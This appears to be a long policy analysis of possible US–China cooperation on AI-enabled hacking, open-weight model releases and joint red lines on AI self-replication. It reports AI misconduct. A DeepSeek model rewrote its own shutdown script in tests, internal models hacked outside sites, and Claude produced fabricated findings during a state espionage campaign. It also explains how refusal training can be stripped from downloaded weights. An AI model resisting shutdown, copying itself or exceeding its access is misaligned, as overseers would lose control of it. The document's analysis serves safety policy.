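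China also had its own reason to worry, because its organisations were left out of Project Glasswing. Through this programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix their systems before attackers found the same flaws. By July, Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese users benefit when a Glasswing member fixes a widely used program, as long as they install the update, but Glasswing probably does little for Chinese-made software. MacCarthy and Schonander think access could help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but consider it politically impossible in Washington. The US government has since restricted foreign access to Mythos.

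AI models have become much better at hacking since then. In the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

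The test conditions favoured the model because the testers had switched off its safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave it a head start. A member of the public couldn't simply repeat the result against a real company, but safeguards would not stop a government with its own copy of a similar model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

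In July the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. But the institute warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

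### What each side accuses the other of

The best-known American accusations concern two Chinese groups with different aims. Volt Typhoon broke into communications, energy, transport and water systems. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis or war, and that it had kept access to some victims for at least five years. Salt Typhoon broke into telephone networks and collected call records. In December 2024, the White House counted at least nine American companies among its victims. Salt Typhoon's work was espionage, which the United States also practises. American officials found Volt Typhoon more alarming because its targets had little intelligence value.

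Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, that China wants leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc during a conflict. They find that American attempts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour.

Washington kept making accusations while it negotiated. On 26 August, a month before Xi's visit, the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains belonging to a group called QTFY, which it described as state-sponsored and employed by a company in Nanjing. The department listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the victims. On 8 October, two weeks after the visit, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had also seized hacking tools run by Integrity Technology Group, a company with Chinese government contracts.

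China denies the accusations and makes similar ones. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the August announcement lacked evidence. He accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of attacking China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time, and of preparing to disrupt it. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had said in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of this. The charge resembles Washington's accusations about Volt Typhoon. *China urges US to build stable cyberspace relations* (Zhang, 2026) reports that after the October seizure, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused Washington of double standards but also proposed dealing with cyber risks through "equal dialogue and negotiation".

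AI companies are now part of the dispute. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By its estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points. Claude also made up some of its findings, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers still had to check its output.

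In July 2026 the accusation went the other way, when China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code. It alleged that the tool could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers without their consent, according to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code*. Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic said this was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and companies copying its models, and that it has since removed the tracker. Both accounts can be true, since a company could track misuse for a legitimate reason and still fail to tell users.

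Before the September summit, the United States wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Neither idea appears in the AI passages that the two governments published afterwards. Laboratories can detect misuse, as Anthropic did in 2025, but Anthropic was exposing a foreign government's hackers. A Chinese company that caught Chinese intelligence officers using its model would be very unlikely to tell Washington, and an American company that caught the NSA doing the same would be similarly unlikely to tell Beijing.

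### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The two governments have tried to restrain hacking before. During Xi's state visit to Washington on 24–25 September 2015, he and President Barack Obama reached an agreement whose main terms Rennack and Theohary list in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*:

- Neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking.
- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help concerning malicious activity.
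- They would promote norms for how states behave in cyberspace.
- They would set up a high-level dialogue.

The ban covered only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", in the White House wording quoted by Conventus Law (2015). Neither side promised to stop stealing weapons designs for its armed forces or personnel files on the other side's officials.

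The United States gave up little under the agreement. When Obama announced it beside Xi, he said that his government did not engage in commercial espionage. China also denied doing so, but if the American accusations were right, it was promising to stop something it profited from. The agreement is therefore a more demanding test than the nuclear pledge, which required neither side to change its behaviour.

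Intrusions fell sharply. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in its interests. It counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

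The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with the whole decline. FireEye's 2016 report *Red Line Drawn* dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, just before the agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

American pressure is one explanation for the drop in Chinese hacking. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, pointed to the embarrassment of a 2013 report that exposed a Chinese army hacking unit, and to the US indictment of five of its officers in 2014. In August 2015, American officials said they were preparing sanctions over commercial theft. That threat fits the steep drop that summer, when Beijing had a strong reason to keep a dispute from spoiling Xi Jinping's visit.

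Another explanation is that Xi wanted less hacking for reasons of his own. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* noted that he was reforming the armed forces and bringing cyber operations under central control. A leader trying to control his army would want to stop officers from stealing secrets for companies that paid them on the side, whatever Washington offered. However, the largest military reorganisation began only at the end of 2015, after most of the decline in hacking.

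Some of the hacking may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. According to Lawfare, FireEye's report described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused". Better concealment probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because American intelligence officials quietly agreed that activity had declined (MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*).

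Hacking of companies also continued after the agreement. Thirteen of the 72 groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan, according to CIO's *FireEye*. The victims included semiconductor firms and an American aerospace company. Those intrusions did not necessarily break the pledge, since the hackers may have wanted military secrets. To prove a violation, an investigator would have to show how the hackers meant to use the stolen files.

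American pressure probably caused most of the drop in thefts, and the agreement let Beijing make its retreat official without losing face. The improvement didn't last. The two governments reaffirmed the terms in October 2017, but in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, the Justice Department charged two men with stealing business secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this broke China's commitment. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less American goodwill to lose by resuming the thefts.

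The pledge therefore seems to have helped for two or three years, while cheating was likely to have serious consequences. American companies could also detect some of the intrusions on their own networks without China's help, an advantage that an AI agreement may lack.

### Pursuing criminals together

As a modest measure, the two governments could help each other investigate criminals who use AI to hack. They already have wording for this from 2015, when they agreed to investigate cybercrimes, collect electronic evidence and act against malicious activity coming from their own territory, according to Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*.

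The two states would have difficulty agreeing on who counts as a criminal. In December 2015, Xinhua reported that Chinese investigators had found that the theft of millions of US government personnel records was an ordinary crime, not a state operation. American officials had long suspected the Chinese government. A government that treats a spying operation as an ordinary crime can appear helpful while protecting the people who ordered it.

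Contractors make it even harder to separate criminal hacking from state hacking. Both of the 2026 seizures concerned private companies that, according to the US, hacked for the Chinese state. If the FBI asked Beijing to arrest their employees, it would be asking Beijing to punish its own suppliers. The request would also show Chinese intelligence what the FBI had discovered, and probably help the hackers avoid detection next time.

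Even if the United States and China hack each other, each would still have good reason to help the other investigate criminals who harm its own people. Suppose a gang in a third country uses a downloaded AI model to empty accounts at one bank in Shanghai and another in Chicago. Each country's police would hold only part of the evidence, and neither government would want to protect the gang. The two sides could start with cases like this, in which both countries have victims and neither suspects the other of involvement. That would exclude the most serious hacking, but it would give investigators practice in exchanging evidence.

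### Telling each other about software flaws

Xiao suggests that the two countries develop ways to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. They could also share warnings about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Mythos caused alarm because it could find such flaws. Once the maker of a program knows about a flaw, it can issue a fix that protects users in both countries.

Governments sometimes keep quiet about the security flaws they find, because hackers can use an unknown flaw to break in. Under a process published by the White House in 2017, American agencies weigh whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and law enforcement. China's system brings in the government earlier. Since September 2021, companies have had two days to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. The rule also forbids sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations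 other than the product's maker. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security.

China's industry ministry takes early reporting of software flaws seriously. In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in software all over the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it, as a security researcher should. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not also promptly told the government.

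This makes it harder to extend something like Glasswing to China. If an American company told a Chinese maker about a flaw in its product, the maker would have to report it to the ministry, possibly before a fix was ready. Chinese intelligence could then use the flaw against anyone running the product, including customers in other countries. Ferren and colleagues point out that AI can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, so even a few days' warning could be valuable to an attacker.

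AI could also make governments more willing to disclose software flaws. A secret flaw is less useful if the other country is likely to find it soon with its own model, and keeping it secret leaves a government's own users exposed in the meantime. This argument is strongest for software that both countries use heavily, and weaker for a program that runs only in the rival's power stations, because the country holding the flaw has nothing of its own to protect.

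A workable rule would be to tell the maker about a flaw first, and the other government only once a fix is available. A state that hacks could follow this rule without giving its rival a new means of attack, though neither side would know how many flaws the other was withholding. The notices should also be private. When China announced the Claude Code problem publicly through its database, users learned of the risk quickly, but the warning also caused another quarrel between the two countries.

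Suspicion about motives would remain. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, said at an event in July that without talks the United States would lose the ability to understand the vulnerabilities in China's AI work, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who read that would hesitate to disclose any vulnerabilities.

### Putting infrastructure off limits

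Xiao also proposes that the two governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure. This would build on the two presidents' 2015 promise not to target critical infrastructure in peacetime, as described in Stanford APARC's *Xi Jinping's Visit to Washington*. The White House's account of the 2015 agreement mentioned this only indirectly, by citing a UN experts' report on how states should behave in cyberspace.

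Volt Typhoon shows the weakness of such a promise. The group gained access to American infrastructure but is not known to have shut any of it down. A rule against causing damage would let China deny a violation while keeping the ability to cause damage in a war, but a rule against access would require both militaries to give up something they apparently value.

The incentive to comply depends on the target.

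| Protected category | What a hacking state could gain | Why it might stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and control | Intelligence, or a way to weaken a nuclear response | The other side might mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack |
| Hospitals | Patient records, but little military advantage | Deaths would bring public outrage and possible retaliation |
| Banks and payment systems | Financial intelligence and a means of pressure | A collapse could spread to its own economy |
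| Power, water and ports | A way to slow an army or frighten the public during a war | It might fear retaliation against its own |

The first three categories look more promising than the last. A state gives up little by sparing hospitals, but Volt Typhoon apparently targeted power and water systems. The categories overlap, since an attack on a city's electricity would also affect its hospitals once their generators ran out of fuel. A short list would still be useful because an official who wanted to stop a reckless operation could cite it.

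Neither side could count on detecting violations quickly. According to Lawfare, a network of hijacked devices that the Justice Department linked to Flax Typhoon ran for more than four years before the authorities disrupted it in September 2024. An intruder who broke into a protected network and then did nothing could stay hidden for as long. AI could help intruders hide as well as help defenders search for them.

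### Voluntary "negative lists"

The two governments could each publish a list of the kinds of AI-enabled hacking they consider unacceptable, instead of protecting particular targets. Xiao calls these voluntary "negative lists" but gives no entries. Their value would depend on what the governments included.

A ban on all AI-directed attacks would fail because both countries' hackers will want the speed that AI offers, and a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a program typed the commands. Requiring human approval would be easier to accept but might change little. In the campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, people still made the main decisions, so the hackers could have argued that they were complying.

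A more promising measure would ban releasing an AI agent that copies itself between networks and that its operators cannot stop. Governments have a selfish reason to avoid such a weapon, since it could damage their own countries' networks. In 2017, NotPetya, destructive software that the United States and Britain blamed on Russia's military, spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets and disrupted companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. An AI agent that could find new ways into networks as it spread might be harder to contain. Intelligence agencies could keep spying under the ban and would lose only this weapon.

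## Keeping powerful models out of the hands of terrorists and criminals

Washington and Beijing can threaten each other with retaliation for hacking, but threats don't work on a gang that neither can find, so both have reason to keep the most dangerous models away from such groups. Bessent put this aim first when he told CNBC, during the Beijing summit in May 2026, that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

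Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". Neither government appears to have published a protocol since, and the AI passages of the September texts do not mention one.

### What the protocol could contain

"Best practices" could cover four different things: protecting a model's files from theft, checking who uses the model, testing it before release, and limiting the publication of its weights.

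Weight security means protecting a model's trained parameters from theft. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the company's filters or monitoring. Companies can make theft harder by limiting how many employees can access the weights and blocking unusually large transfers out of their networks. Both governments want this protection for their own companies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims to stop malicious actors from stealing or misusing American technology, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Chinese officials have discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

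Both governments have also looked at screening users, but mainly by nationality. In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington lifted the restriction on Fable after the company added safeguards, but kept Mythos restricted to approved American organisations. Nationality is a poor way to identify terrorists, and companies struggle to screen for it. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, notes that Chinese researchers commonly reach American models through proxies overseas.

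Both sides support testing before release, at least as a subject for the exchanges that Bessent expects. Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. It wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (ifeng, 2026). An agency official also said that China would keep encouraging open AI development.

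Neither government has endorsed a shared limit on publishing model weights. But such a limit would do the most to achieve Bessent's stated aim, because a criminal who can download a model does not need to steal it or open an account.

### What a downloader gets

When someone uses a model through a company's website, one program typically screens the question and another screens the answer. The company can also close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents. These safeguards run on the company's computers and aren't included when someone downloads the model. Concordia AI found in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's guardrails on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

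Developers usually also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This training remains in the weights when they are copied, but it is easy to undo. A model first learns chemistry and programming from an enormous amount of text, and only later learns to decline certain questions. The later training mostly changes whether the model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can train the model a little further on examples in which it complies, or find the internal pattern that accompanies refusals and suppress it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimated that removing safeguards from one leading Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

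A more robust safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't extract knowledge that a model never learned. This works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out papers on enhancing a virus and still have a useful model, but finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Even in biology, a determined user could give the model some of the missing papers later.

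A developer also cannot take a release back. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China (2026). At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Moonshot could delete its own upload, but not other people's copies. Users also modify the files and pass them on under new names. Developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

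Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and that an attacker also needs expertise. These requirements are a good reason to doubt that every release arms thousands of terrorists, but a gang may need only one copy, running slowly on rented machines. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut off access by closing an account.

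### Why both governments like open weights

A rule against publishing the most capable models would have little effect on the leading American companies, which already keep theirs closed, but it would force several of the leading Chinese companies to change how they do business.

Those companies have practical reasons for openness. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A company short of chips can't easily serve customers worldwide, but it can let them run the model on their own machines. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Openness also helps with trust. Li Zixuan of Zhipu (Z.ai) said that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning a service that would send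 their data to a Chinese company.

Beijing also sees a security benefit. Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run an open-weight model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. That argument must have looked stronger in June, when Anthropic's users lost access to Fable because of a US government order. Open models also bring China influence abroad. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of global downloads of open models over the past year, compared with 15.8% for American models, according to a study cited by ifeng. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

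Some of the benefits reach defenders everywhere, including the Hugging Face team that used an open Chinese model against an intruder.

The US government also supports open weights in principle. In its 2025 action plan, it credited open models with "geostrategic value" and promised to "create a supportive environment" for them, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

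On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report calling the spread of Chinese models through American business a security risk. They compared it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing, and accused Chinese developers of copying American models' outputs. Their most serious evidence on misuse came from an American developer, which reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The developer put this ability at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld only five months earlier. The talks that Mythos helped to restart had not yet produced any rule on access, although a model with comparable hacking skills was already free to download.

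*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures would make American buyers less dependent on China. They would hardly affect terrorists, because the bans wouldn't cover terrorists' use of Chinese models and an equally capable American open model would serve them just as well.

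An American negotiator who asked Beijing to stop publishing weights would therefore be asking for something Washington does not require at home. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against trying, because China would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies using safety as a pretext. They are probably right about how China would react, but avoiding the subject would leave a large gap in the protocol.

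### Signs of restraint in China

Beijing may limit releases for its own reasons. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source but also called for security and "controllability". Webster takes this as a sign that the government has not decided how to balance openness and security.

Chinese lawyers and officials discussed several ways to strike that balance during 2026. At a May roundtable organised by a court within China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open technology, while advanced technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Over the following weeks, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. In October, two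 ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including a ban covering the generation of malicious code, at about the same time as Z.ai's latest weights became available, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

These proposals are partly meant to keep a national asset from foreigners, including the US government. But a Chinese model kept inside China is also harder for foreign terrorists to get.

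The most detailed plan comes from a company, DeepSeek. Under a policy it published on 3 December, approval to offer a model online no longer covers publishing its weights. DeepSeek will remove the online guardrails from every model it intends to publish and test it in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control. The next step in each area depends on how the model compares with others.

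| DeepSeek's level | How the new model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risks, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as capable as the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below its red lines |

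Testing without guardrails is an improvement because it measures something closer to what an attacker would download. The comparison with other models is less reassuring, because if a rival published a model that could help design a pathogen, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would face only the ordinary assessment. That may be reasonable, since the second release might add little danger, but it lets the least cautious company set the standard for all the others.

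DeepSeek also judges itself. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that its committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams including safety, legal and product, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits. A government rule could set such limits for every company, regardless of what its rivals had already released.

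### Three versions compared

Whether the protocol stops a criminal gang from getting a model that can hack into banks depends on how the gang tries to get it and on how much the two governments have agreed to.

| How the gang gets the model | Weight security only | Shared testing practice | Release limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bribes an employee to copy a closed model | May prevent the theft | Little effect | No effect |
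| It opens an account under a false name | No effect | Helps the company find dangerous requests that its filters miss | No effect |
| It downloads an open-weight model | No effect | Shows the danger before publication, but the company may publish anyway | Prevents it, if the model is above the limit and no copy has leaked |

A measure limited to securing model weights would be the easiest to announce. Each government could tell its own laboratories to guard their models better and inform the other that it had done so. The two governments are much less likely to exchange security details, which could help the other side's spies steal models. Chinese intelligence may be the thief an American laboratory fears most, and Chinese laboratories have the same worry about American spies. The two sides could still agree to warn each other if criminals stole a powerful model.

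Shared testing practice would do more, and it does not require Chinese companies to close their models. It would be most useful to agree on how to test models that people will be able to download. CAISI and DeepSeek both already test such models without the online guardrails. They could add a second test, in which specialists spend a few thousand dollars trying to train away the refusals and then measure what the model can do. If this makes a model dangerous, it is not safe to publish, and testers in both countries could report that without revealing any dangerous answers.

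MacCarthy would go further and have the United States bar sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that have not passed American safety tests. That would make dangerous models harder to find, but a developer could use a site in another country, and Chinese experts have already objected to American-defined risk assessments. The rule would also turn the testing exchange into a restriction on releasing models.

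The two governments can probably agree to protect closed models and compare tests, but probably not yet to bar companies from publishing the weights of models that fail. Chinese companies would lose customers and influence abroad under such a rule, while American companies would give up little. Beijing would have to accept that loss to reduce a danger that currently worries Washington more.

Webster thinks Chinese officials might step in if a cyber disaster were traced to a Chinese model, or if a laboratory demonstrated that AI can help make a new pathogen. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy, expects that China may come to judge models at the level of Mythos too dangerous for open release.

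Chinese experts have also told Webster that American companies, being ahead, will probably encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to stop a release. That plan depends on Beijing learning what the Americans found, so China has a reason to want the testing exchange. The United States has a reason to share warnings even with a rival. If American testers discover in March that a new capability makes a model too dangerous to publish, telling Beijing then is far more useful than complaining in September, after a Chinese company has published a model with the same capability.

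## Declaring red lines together

Beijing is unlikely to agree soon to a limit on publishing model weights. A joint red-line declaration might be easier. Both governments would publish the same sentence naming a capability, behaviour or use of AI that they treat as unacceptable, and each would decide how to prevent it. The declaration would be a political promise, without a treaty's inspectors or penalties. The Lima pledge on nuclear weapons comes closest to this, but the AI passages published after the 2026 summits contain no red line for frontier AI.

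Scientists have already written several red lines that could serve as drafts for a joint US–China declaration. Their statements commit only the people who signed them, so a scientist can endorse a red line simply because its aim is right. Before agreeing to the same red line, a government official has to consider whether the country's own companies already cross it and how the other government might use it in a dispute.

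### The scientists' drafts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings that have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. The March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five red lines. The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on AI systems that deceive their makers. In September 2025, two non-profit groups launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations.

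| | IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | IDAIS-Shanghai, 2025 | Global Call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signatories want | No AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks undue power, helps design weapons of mass destruction, carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or hides such abilities | "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate checks | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026; the campaign gives examples but endorses none |
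| Chinese signatories | Scientists, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research | Scientists, Fu Ying, a co-founder of StepFun and an official research academy's AI director | Scientists; Z.ai (Zhipu) and several research institutes as organisations |
| Staff of leading American AI companies | None | One Anthropic researcher | People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as individuals |
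| National governments | None | None | None |

No leading American AI company signed the Global Call, although OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it as an individual. Taiwan's cyber ambassador also signed, which did not deter the Chinese institutes from signing but would make the document awkward for Beijing to endorse.

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The US government has shown less interest. The Global Call's organisers hoped that a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026 would define red lines. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

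### Turning one line into a rule

The Beijing statement rules out any AI system that is "able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help. The limit on copying matters because switching off a misbehaving agent achieves little if a copy is running elsewhere.

A red line on self-replication would be more practical if it prohibited AI systems from copying themselves, rather than from being able to. A government that declared the ability unacceptable might soon find its own companies in breach. Copying involves moving files to a rented server and starting a program there, which is ordinary computer administration, and companies sell agents that do such work. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its own weights, whereas one built on a closed model would have to steal them first. The Global Call's organisers cite a forecast that AI could become capable of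 replicating and spreading across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

"Human approval" is also harder to define than it looks. Cloud software routinely copies models onto extra servers when demand rises, and nobody approves each copy. Meanwhile, a criminal who orders an agent to spread through a bank's network has, in a sense, given human approval. A usable definition could read:

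> No AI system may place or start a working copy of itself, modified or not, on any computer unless the person responsible for the system has approved in advance that computer or a group that includes it, and the computer's owner has agreed.

To test a model, evaluators could put it on a network of dummy computers, some of them outside the approved group. They would first test whether it can copy itself to a computer outside the group by telling it to do so. Then they would give it ordinary work and a reason to copy itself, such as a notice that it will be shut down before it can finish. A copy would count if it kept running after the evaluators switched off the original. Given the escapes of 2026, they should physically isolate the network before starting.

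In real use, one unapproved copy would be a breach. For testing, the governments could set a threshold of no unapproved copies in 1,000 runs of ordinary work. A model that met this threshold could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3% (with no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of runs). At that rate, an agent that handled a million tasks a day could make 3,000 copies a day. Most real tasks would be less likely to lead to copying than the test was, but a model that can copy itself when told to would still need outside controls, such as limits on what it can send out of its network.

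These numbers belong in a technical annex that experts can revise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar suggestion for a much more ambitious treaty, noting that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

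The company running the system would report a breach to its own government (CAISI in the United States, probably the Cyberspace Administration in China). If the copy might have reached the other country, the company's government would notify the other through the incident channel. The company would also shut down every copy it could find and cut the agent's network access until it understood the cause. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily took a similar step in July. They paused training on new models after internal models had hacked outside sites, and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Officials could later review the breach in a standing forum such as the one Godek and Elmgren propose.

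As a tougher consequence, the Beijing scientists wanted access to global markets to depend on rules that pass an international audit. Between the United States and China, that would be hard to distinguish from a trade restriction. It would also not address the hardest case, in which an anonymous user runs a downloaded model that no company can shut off.

### What vague wording buys

Each step towards a usable rule would make the declaration harder to sign.

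| Wording | Who could sign | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| AI must always remain under human control | Almost any government | Nothing anyone could point to |
| No AI system may copy itself without human approval | Most governments, as long as nobody defines "approval" | An outright escape, but not a copy that a criminal or spy ordered |
| The definition above, without the owner's agreement | Governments willing to hold their companies to it | Copies outside the computers that the responsible person approved |
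| The full definition | Governments willing to restrain their own hackers as well | Also, copies on computers whose owners have not agreed |

The last row is probably not feasible for now, because both countries' intelligence agencies break into computers without the owners' agreement and may want AI tools that spread by themselves. Removing the requirement for the owner's agreement would make the red line easier to accept. But it would also let a gang approve its own agent's attacks, so the governments would have to rely on ordinary criminal law to deal with those attacks.

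Official language so far mostly fits in the first row. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai uses the same phrase as Xi, saying that AI "always remains under human control". According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

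Experts also find it easier to agree on areas of risk than on specific red lines. The Global Call's organisers say the same six areas, including loss of control, came up at all their workshops. But the red lines that participants suggested in another set of discussions did "not represent full consensus", according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

A broadly worded red line may do little to constrain a company. Z.ai's chief executive, for example, signed the Beijing statement, which rules out AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". In September 2026 an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Z.ai could reply that building an attack is different from carrying one out, or that nobody had shown serious losses.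 Without an agreed test, it is hard to say whether the model crossed the line.

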